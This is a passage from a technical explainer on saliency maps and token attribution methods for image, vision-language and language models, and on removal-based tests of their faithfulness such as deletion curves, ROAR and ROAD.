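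To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the map by the result of guided backpropagation, a gradient method that scores single pixels. The combined map can show a cat's stripes and ears. But in their example, guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for "cat" and "dog", so only the coarse map distinguishes the classes. Grad-CAM's main advantage is speed. It takes one forward run and part of a backward run, and in that example its map closely resembled an occlusion map that took far more computation.

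### Transformers and models that read images and text

A vision transformer divides a photograph into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from other tokens in proportions called attention weights. An analyst can make a map by scoring each patch's token and placing the score at that patch's position in the photograph.

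Attention weights can be drawn directly as a map, but because they are never negative, they show only how much information one token takes from another, not whether that information raises or lowers the class score. Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights across layers to trace information back to the patches, has the same limitation. AttnLRP instead extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers.

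A vision-language model reads an image and a text prompt and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each output token can have its own saliency map. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each image patch directly adds to the next token's raw score through the attention weights, and sets negative contributions to zero. The model already computes the necessary numbers as it writes, so the maps need no extra runs. The researchers acknowledge that their maps may be less faithful than maps from slower methods because they leave out indirect effects.

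The maps were tested on a small vision-language model with 1,000 captioned photographs. The table shows the likelihood the model assigns to its original response after the highest-scoring pixels are removed or restored. The scale is based on the logarithm of that likelihood and runs from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the full photograph.

| Method | 5% removed (lower is better) | 30% removed (lower is better) | 30% restored (higher is better) |
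|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.2 | 78.3 | 28.0 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Saliency-R1 | 71.0 | 50.3 | 45.2 |

Grad-CAM, designed for convolutional networks, did worst of these four. Saliency-R1 did best when pixels were removed, and roughly tied with AttnLRP when they were restored.

Gong and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for maps that fall inside boxes people had drawn around the relevant objects. They describe the result as more faithful reasoning, but agreement with human boxes measures plausibility. After this training, a map inside the box is weaker evidence that the model used the object, because the training directly rewarded such maps.

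Another problem arises when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that words tend to outrank image patches when a method ranks both together. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two existing methods put no image patch among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Many of those tokens were option letters and punctuation.

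The other problem is that a patch can affect the answer through words the model writes along the way. In a photograph of an officer, a method that counted only direct effects ranked the officer's cap 164th of 176 patches. Following the single strongest path through the written reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. Their method, VTRACE, stores the direct contribution of each token to each later token in a matrix W, rescaled so that its largest entry is about 1. It adds up all direct and indirect paths as

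γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …,

where γ sets how much longer paths count.

VTRACE then rescales the image scores using Shapley values, with the image and the text as the two players. Suppose hiding the image lowers the response's log-likelihood by 3, hiding the text lowers it by 4, and hiding both lowers it by 9. Hiding the image therefore lowers it by 3 when the text is visible and by 5 when the text is already hidden. The image's Shapley value is the average of these, 4, and the text's, calculated the same way, is 5. VTRACE therefore scales the image scores so that their total is four fifths of the text's total. This can change how patches rank against words, but the order of the patches themselves stays the same.

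On six sets of visual reasoning questions, VTRACE beat the best of seven earlier methods by about 7% in tests that restored the highest-scoring tokens and 18% in tests that removed them. Most of the gain came from adding up the paths. Without that step, the removal score worsened from 0.187 to 0.273, while leaving out the rescaling worsened it only to 0.200.

### Combining the colour channels

LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM give one score per location, but gradients and Integrated Gradients give each pixel three scores, one each for red, green and blue. Tětková and colleagues compare four ways to combine the three scores. For a pixel with scores of 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2, the results are as follows.

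| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.5 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.7 |
| Root of the mean square | 0.51 |

The same pixel is invisible under the first rule but may be among the brightest under the third, which Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013. The last two rules also discard the sign, so the map no longer shows whether a pixel counts for or against the class. If the attribution method satisfies completeness, adding the three scores preserves the total.

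### How the display changes the message

Smilkov and colleagues found that taking the absolute value of the gradient gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, where the gradient's sign often depends on the background. For example, making a ball brighter can raise the classifier's score for "ball" if the background is dark and lower it if the background is bright. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the dataset they used.

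A few pixels often score far higher than the rest, which can leave the rest of the map almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the scores at the 99th percentile. In a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, this gives about 500 pixels the same maximum colour, even if their original scores differed.

The next table uses invented scores for five regions of a horse photograph. Each display gives a region's brightness as a percentage of the maximum.

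| Display | Printed label | Head | Body | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Absolute values, no cap | 100% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Negative scores set to zero, no cap | 100% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Absolute values, capped at 5 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Mask showing scores above 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Without a cap on the saliency values, the map suggests that the classifier relies on the printed label. With the cap, the horse's head looks as important as the label, and the sky almost as important. The mask suggests that the classifier recognizes the horse and responds only secondarily to the label.

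Scaling also affects comparisons between photographs. If software assigns the brightest colour to the highest score in every map, a map with a maximum of 0.02 looks as strong as one with a maximum of 0.8. Tětková and colleagues avoid this by using one scale for a whole set of maps from the same method. The scale's limit is the set's 99th percentile.

Smoothing spreads a high score over its neighbours. For example, replacing each of three adjacent scores of 0, 9 and 0 with their average turns them all into 3, so a sharp spot becomes a faint area. An overlay can also mislead, because the photograph's edges and colours show through the heat map and make the map's boundaries look more precise than they are.

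Many maps use a rainbow scale from dark blue for low scores to red for high ones. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses this scale because it is the norm for saliency maps, but acknowledges that it is controversial. Readers can't assume that red means important. In the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM maps, but blue marks it in the occlusion maps beside them. When scores can be positive or negative, a scale with a neutral colour at zero and a different colour on each side distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it.

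Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed people Grad-CAM maps as masks, contour lines or heat maps and asked whether each map matched an object in the photograph. Their answers depended on the form of display. People also accepted maps that covered too much of the picture more readily than maps that covered too little of the object. A low threshold or heavy smoothing could therefore make a map more convincing without making it more faithful.

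### Shortcuts that maps helped to find

The best-known discovery comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain an older type of image classifier, not a deep network. For some horse photographs, the maps highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the dataset's horse photographs had such a tag. Removing the tag from a photograph stopped the classifier from recognizing the horse, and adding it to a photograph of a car changed the classifier's answer to "horse". These edits show that the tag affected the output, which the map alone could only suggest.

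In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images came from different sources, so a network could do well by recognizing the source. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps suggested a reason by highlighting areas outside the lungs, including the printed markers for the patient's left or right side. When the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images, the networks' outputs shifted, which confirmed that the networks relied partly on the markers.

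*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trained a small network to recognize 38 hand signs and used Grad-CAM maps to check whether it relied on the background as a shortcut. The maps highlighted the signing hand instead. Removing and restoring the highlighted pixels supported this reading, as did a check that the maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. But accuracy fell from 96.4% in the main test to 85.2% in a test containing six people absent from the training data. The maps could not reveal this weakness because they show where the network's evidence was in the image, but not whether that evidence was the sign itself or something particular to the signer's hand.

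## Highlighting words in a classified text

To highlight the words of a text, an analyst makes many of the same choices as for a saliency map. Suppose a classifier reads the review "Unwatchable. The acting is not good." and outputs a number from 0 to 1 for how positive it is. The analyst colours the words in five steps:

1. Split the review into tokens. Most language models keep common words whole and break rare ones into pieces, so "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able".
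2. Choose the output to explain. If it is the positive output, a negative score marks evidence for a bad review. If it is the probability of "negative", every sign flips.
3. Score each token with a method such as SHAP, LIME or Integrated Gradients. For SHAP and LIME, the analyst also has to choose between deleting and masking the missing tokens.
4. Merge the token scores into word scores.
5. Colour the words, for example green for positive scores and red for negative ones, with a deeper colour for a larger score.

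The rule for merging token scores into a word score affects which words stand out. If "un", "watch" and "able" score −0.20, 0.10 and −0.15, their sum is −0.25 and their mean is about −0.08. Adding preserves completeness, as it does for the colour channels of a pixel. Averaging makes a word look weaker just because the tokenizer split it. Adding the absolute values gives 0.45, which overstates the word's effect and loses its sign.

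### From a list of slopes to one score

A neural network represents each token by an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers. A gradient method therefore gives each token a list of slopes, one for each number, which the analyst has to reduce to a single score. Suppose a token's embedding is (2, −1, 1) and the slopes of the positive output are (0.3, 0.4, −0.5).

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
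|---|---|---|
| Multiply each slope by its number and add | 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Take the absolute value of that sum | 0.3 without its sign | 0.3 |
| Take the length of the list of slopes | √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25) | 0.71 |
| Add the slopes | 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first rule, gradient times input, keeps the sign. Integrated Gradients also sums across the embedding's dimensions, but it multiplies average gradients by the embedding's difference from a baseline, so its token scores satisfy completeness.

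The length is never negative. It measures the most the output could change if the embedding moved a very small fixed distance in any direction, so it describes sensitivity, not what the token contributed. Adding the slopes gives a signed score, but the sign means little. It shows whether the output would rise or fall if every number in the embedding increased by the same small amount, and that change doesn't correspond to any particular word.

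A two-colour display needs signed scores. If a method gives only the size of each score, the analyst should use one colour. A deep shade then shows that a word matters, but not which label it supports.

### What single-word colours hide

Suppose that for the phrase "not good" on its own, the positive output is 0.5 with neither word present, 0.4 with only "not", 0.9 with only "good" and 0.1 with both. The SHAP values are then −0.45 for "not" and 0.05 for "good".

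| Word | Change when added first | Change when added second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.45 |
| good | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.05 |

The scores add up to −0.4, the difference between 0.1 and 0.5. "Good" has a large effect in each order, but the two effects nearly cancel, and "not" has little effect by itself. In the display, "not" is deep red and "good" has one ninth of that depth, so "good" looks almost blank. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier ignores "good" and treats "not" as a very negative word.

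The word scores cannot show that the two words interact. A different classifier might output 0.5 for neither word, 0.05 for "not", 0.55 for "good" and 0.1 for both. In that classifier, "not" lowers the output by 0.45 and "good" raises it by 0.05, whether or not the other word is present. The words get the same scores, and so the same colours, for both classifiers.

Removing one word at a time from the full phrase gives different scores again. Without "not" the output rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and without "good" it rises to 0.4. "Not" therefore gets a score of −0.8 and "good" gets −0.3, which turns "good" red. The scores add up to −1.1, although the output is only 0.4 below its value for the empty text.

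A score for the pair restores the missing information. It is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave unexplained:

pair effect = output with both − output with "not" − output with "good" + output with neither = 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7.

The analyst can then report −0.1 for "not", 0.4 for "good" and −0.7 for the pair, which again add up to −0.4. SHAP splits the pair effect equally between the two words, giving −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05 for "good". For the second classifier the pair effect is zero, so the explanations of the two classifiers now differ.

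A simpler fix is to treat "not good" as a single feature, which scores −0.4 and makes the whole phrase red. This needs no new display, but the analyst has to pick the phrases in advance and may miss a "not" that is far from the word it negates. Scoring every pair of words avoids that problem but takes more computation. A 50-word review has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a pair's effect can change with the other words present, so the analyst has to average it over many coalitions. Few readers could take in all the results, so the analyst would show only the largest pair effects.

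### The dispute over attention weights

Many text networks use attention weights, the proportions in which they combine information from different positions in the text. Colouring words by these weights takes no extra computation, and researchers often presented the coloured text as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this claim in *Attention is not Explanation*.

They worked mainly with a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the text forwards and backwards and stores a list of numbers for each position. Each list also carries information about the surrounding words, so a high weight at the position of "good" doesn't necessarily mean the word itself mattered.

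Their first experiment compared the attention ranking of the words with rankings from gradients and from removing one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with word removal. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it averaged about 0.1 with both. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

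Jain and Wallace then changed the trained network's attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. They also searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged, and very often found some. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

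Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. In a trained network, the parts that compute the weights are trained together with the rest. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only possible one. An average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many different weightings are bound to give the same result.

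They proposed four tests. The first retrains the network with all the attention weights fixed as equal, to see whether attention helps at all. On two news datasets it hardly helped, as equal weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They set both datasets aside, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On hospital records of diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

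The second test retrains the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights stayed similar on short sentences from film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients less remarkable.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. Arbitrary weights shouldn't help this network. The fourth test trains a complete second network whose predictions match the first network's but whose attention weights are as different as possible. Such networks exist, but their weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. The table shows the simple network's F1 score with weights from each source.

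| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Review sentences | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original LSTM | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights helped and the alternative weights were much worse. On the fourth, the anaemia records, the two sets were equally good. These results are evidence that attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be useful to the simple network without the LSTM having relied on it.

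The alternative weights may also be easiest to find for classifiers with few labels. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the trained adversary on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and could not get it to produce different weights for either task.

Newer tests use large language models instead of LSTMs. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, LTP, with several attention and gradient scores on Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct answer, then repeated the test keeping only those tokens. The table gives the second result minus the first, each summarized over many token counts, so higher is better.

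| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Mean attention did better than Integrated Gradients on all three tasks, though only slightly on film reviews. The plain gradient did worse than random scores on two of the tasks. If gradients perform this poorly in a given model, a mismatch between them and attention is only weak evidence against attention, which weakens the first experiment of 2019 as a general test. But removing words one at a time doesn't have this weakness, and its results also differed from the LSTM's attention.

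Raw attention weights can therefore give a reasonable first ranking of words, but someone has to check them for each model and task. They did worse than LTP in every comparison, most clearly on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. As with images, they can't show whether "good" counted for or against a label.

### When a large language model classifies or writes

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the probabilities it assigns to its whole vocabulary. It can classify a review if the prompt asks for "positive" or "negative". As with images, the explanation can then target the difference between the two labels' raw scores instead of the raw score of the chosen label alone. Jantsch and colleagues point out that one token's raw score does not reflect effects that only lower the scores of other tokens, so a word that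 mainly lowers the score of "positive" would get too little credit for the answer "negative".

The prompt also contains instructions, and removing "positive or negative?" may change the answer more than removing any word of the review. An analyst who only wants to know which words of the review mattered can leave the instructions in place and score only the review's tokens. Jantsch and colleagues did this when they removed tokens in their film-review test.

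Sometimes no single output token represents the answer, for instance when the model writes "The reviewer hated it". Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, explain the probability of the whole response instead:

score of a prompt token = log [ P(response, given the prompt) / P(response, given the prompt with that token unknown) ].

The second probability is an average over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns it there. Suppose the prompt is "not good" and the model answers "negative" with probability 0.9. When the first word is hidden, the model assigns probability 0.4 to "not" and 0.6 to "very", and it would answer "negative" to "very good" with probability 0.05. The average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39, so the score of "not" is log(0.9/0.39) = 0.84. This is a conditional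 value function for a single missing token, with the model supplying the replacements. Like infilling for images, it gives a score near zero to a word that the rest of the prompt makes nearly certain. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

If the model writes out its reasoning before the label, the review can also affect the label indirectly, through that reasoning. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticize the common practice of adding up only the prompt's direct scores. Suppose the label's direct scores are 0.2 for the review's first sentence, 0.1 for its second and 0.7 for a sentence of reasoning. The reasoning depends 0.1 on the first sentence of the review and 0.9 on the second. The totals are

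- first sentence: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27
- second sentence: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73.

The direct scores alone would put the first sentence ahead. Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, does this calculation for all paths through the generated text, much as VTRACE does for images, and can start from any method's scores. They tested it with five scoring methods on four models of three to eight billion parameters. One task used arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the total score was between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE covered more of the relevant sentences than direct scores did in 17 of 20 comparisons, but average coverage never exceeded 64%. CAGE also did better in all 80 main comparisons in tests that removed the highest-scoring sentences first.

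CAGE sets negative scores to zero before combining the scores, because negative values would make the totals unstable. It can therefore show that a sentence influenced the label, but not that the sentence counted against it.

Highlighting words takes longer in long prompts. Masking each token of a 2,000-token prompt once takes 2,000 runs of the model, and estimating SHAP values can take many more. Walker and Ewetz score whole sentences to save computation, but a sentence's score doesn't show the separate effect of a phrase such as "not good". Gradient methods need fewer runs. Integrated Gradients takes one backward pass for each point on its path, and Walker and Ewetz used 20 points. The plain gradient and gradient times input take only one pass for each output they explain, although each pass takes longer for a longer prompt. However, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) found in *Jacobian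 Scopes* that the earliest tokens of a long input had raised scores. They attribute these scores to attention sinks, tokens near the start that draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Attention sinks may also explain a deep colour on the first word of a prompt.

### Methods from 2026

Jacobian Scopes are three gradient scores that differ in which output they explain. Semantic Scope explains the raw score of one chosen token. Fisher Scope explains the whole distribution over possible next tokens, by following the small change in the model's final hidden state that would alter the distribution most. Temperature Scope explains how confident the model is. Each takes a single backward pass and uses the length of the list of slopes as each input token's score, so the scores have no sign. Semantic Scope is the closest match for a sentiment label. The other two suit tasks such as translation,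 where many next words may be acceptable.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on predicting the last word of a passage and on translating from German to English, with six models of one to four billion parameters. They replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct token. For each model and task, they compared the best Scope with the better of two older methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The Scope was significantly better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. One was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients was better in the other, which was translation with the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

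The gains were small. On last-word prediction with the smallest Llama model, the average drop was 1.32 for the best Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26 for random tokens. The comparison also gives the new methods a slight advantage, because it takes the best of three new methods but the better of only two old ones. Surprisingly, Fisher and Temperature Scope usually matched or beat the methods that explain the correct token directly, although the test measures only that token's probability.

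Gradient times input did well in this test, but in the test by Jantsch and colleagues, which used factual sentences and film reviews, it did hardly better than random scores. A gradient method's good result on one model and task is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on others.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities for each token:

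score = flow × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × masking effect).

The flow estimates how much information travels from the token to the output position through the attention layers. The curvature measures how quickly the slopes change, which can reveal an effect where the slope is zero. The masking effect is how much the distribution of the next token changes when the analyst masks the token being scored. All three are zero or positive, so HETA scores have no sign either.

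Pramanik and colleagues say that the curvature captures interactions between tokens, but their formula for a token uses only second derivatives with respect to that token's own embedding. Measuring how "not" changes the effect of "good" would require mixed derivatives with respect to both embeddings.

The main test of HETA perturbs the input according to the scores and measures how far the output shifts. On texts that require a model to connect words across a distracting sentence, HETA scored 10.3 with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, against 2.05 for the best of nine older methods. Its lead was similar on two larger models. Some advantage is expected, because the HETA score already includes a masking effect that resembles this test.

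A second test is harder to accept. It joins an irrelevant story to a science passage that answers a question, then subtracts the story's share of the total score from the passage's share. A method with no negative scores can therefore get at most 1, but the reported results for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10. Two GPT models labeled the relevant words, although the results table describes the labels as human annotations. HETA needs more time and memory than simpler methods, especially on long texts. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Pramanik and colleagues computed the curvature in only the last six layers.

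LTP, the method that led the comparison with attention, keeps the sign of each token's score. It starts from the numbers the model uses to compute the answer token's raw score and passes them backwards through the layers, holding the values recorded in the forward run fixed. At the input, it multiplies the result for each token by that token's embedding and adds up the products. On questions about a passage, LTP took 129 seconds, while a method that reruns the model for each component took 5,371. But Jantsch and colleagues warn that LTP may be less faithful where components interact strongly, because it replaces each layer with a linear approximation and drops the mixed second derivatives.

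In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) score the words that LLMs read when classifying sentiment, hate speech and fake news. They find the main patterns in how the model's hidden state changes from token to token, and score each token by how strongly its own change follows those patterns. The formula does not use the model's output for the label. They report better results than Integrated Gradients and a gradient version of SHAP, but they count a word as correct if GPT-4.1 ranked it as important for the label. Two human annotators broadly agreed with GPT-4.1's rankings, so the test is a reasonable measure of plausibility, but it can't detect a classifier that reaches the right label by relying on the wrong words.

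## Testing faithfulness by removing features

If an explanation correctly identifies the features a model relies on, removing those features should change the output more than removing others. This test doesn't depend on what people expect to see. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes a car partly from the road. If a saliency map highlights the road, a removal test would not count that as an error.

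### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test for a saliency map has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Remove them in that order, a few at a time, for example by turning them grey.
3. After each step, run the network and record the probability of the class.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

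A low area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high area is good. With K equal steps and a probability of pₖ after step k, the area in either test is

area = (p₀/2 + p₁ + … + pₖ₋₁ + pₖ/2) / K, with k = K in the last two terms.

Suppose an analyst divides a photograph of a dog into five regions and removes them one by one, first in the order the saliency map ranks them and then in a random order.

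| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

An area of 0.26 means little unless the analyst knows that a random order gives 0.54. In practice, the control should average many random orders. Some methods don't beat this control. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion tests on 2,000 photographs, in which occlusion did worse than random in three of four comparisons. In one, occlusion scored 0.154, random 0.233 and RISE 0.546.

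The choice of filler also affects these tests. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region restored on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred photograph, which avoids sharp edges around the restored parts. For deletion they use a constant grey, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

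Deletion and insertion can favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion starts from the real photograph and so tests the network near it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far away. Spread-out maps do well in insertion because they restore secondary evidence early, and sharp maps do well in deletion. The first few steps also strongly affect the area under both curves. Areas are not comparable between tests that stop at different points, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists work that removes 3.6%, 30%, 50% or all of the pixels.

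### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support each answer. If P is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text, then

comprehensiveness = P(full text) − P(text without the top words)

sufficiency = P(full text) − P(top words only).

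Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability is 0.40 without the top words and 0.85 with only the top words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

For the control, the analyst picks the same number of words at random. If the probability is 0.80 without these words and 0.55 with only these words, comprehensiveness is 0.10 and sufficiency is 0.35, so the top words do better on both measures. The number must be the same because a longer selection has an advantage. Selecting every word gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but doesn't show which words matter.

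The two measures can also disagree. Suppose the review contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", and either word is enough for the model to classify it as negative. An explanation that highlights only "dreadful" has good sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because "unwatchable" keeps the probability high when "dreadful" is removed. The comprehensiveness is low because the explanation is incomplete, even though the model does use "dreadful".

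### The problem of damaged inputs

The main objection to all these tests is that removing features can produce inputs unlike the model's training data, such as images with grey patches or sentences with missing words. The output may then drop because the input is unusual, not because it lacks evidence. The same problem arises when SHAP or LIME computes scores.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, and the original network failed largely because it had never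 seen such images.

When removing random pixels does this much damage, almost any ranking looks good. Comparing a method with random removal helps, but the two may not make the image equally unnatural. Thousands of scattered grey pixels create edges all over a photograph, while one grey square creates only four. A compact map and a random ranking can therefore score differently because of the shape of the removed areas.

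### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is to let the network get used to the damage. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Use one method to score the pixels of every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10% of pixels in each photograph with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training photographs and measure its accuracy on the damaged test photographs.
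4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks at each level.

A large fall in accuracy counts in the method's favour. The researchers tested 18 versions of the methods on three sets of photographs. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad also failed to beat the random ranking. Two variants of it did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

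These results don't show that Integrated Gradients is less faithful than guessing, because they come from a retrained network and the scores explain the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR is better at showing which features matter in the dataset. Suppose a network recognizes dogs only by their heads, and a map correctly highlights the heads. If the heads are removed, a new network can learn to recognize the bodies instead, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map gets a poor result.

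An artificial test that Hooker and colleagues use to support ROAR has the same problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and deliberately ranked the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these 12. With retraining, it held until they began to remove the informative four. They concluded that only ROAR had exposed the bad ranking. But all 16 features also shared a source of noise, and a linear model fitted by least squares generally gives weight to the 12 uninformative features to cancel that noise. The original model therefore did use them, so at least part of the drop without retraining correctly reflected its reliance on them.

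*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that retraining can also let the network learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest removes the object, but the retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the grey hole. Accuracy then stays high, which makes the map look bad.

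In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that this happens with real photographs. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but showed it only which pixels a method had selected, not the pixels' colours. With one method's selections, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs.

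### Filling the holes plausibly

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the holes hard to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

new value = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12.

If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 60 and the diagonal ones 30, the new value is 240/6 + 120/12 = 50. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognize filled pixels by their exact averages.

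To see whether this made results more consistent, Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods with two tests. One removed the highest-scoring pixels first, which should lower accuracy quickly. The other removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should keep accuracy high longest. The table gives the correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | One fixed colour | Neighbour average |
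|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, the ranking of methods depended on the order of removal. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and the best when the lowest-scoring were removed first. When removed pixels were replaced with an average of their neighbours, it was the best in both tests. SmoothGrad's poor result in the original ROAR experiments may therefore be partly due to how the removed pixels were filled in.

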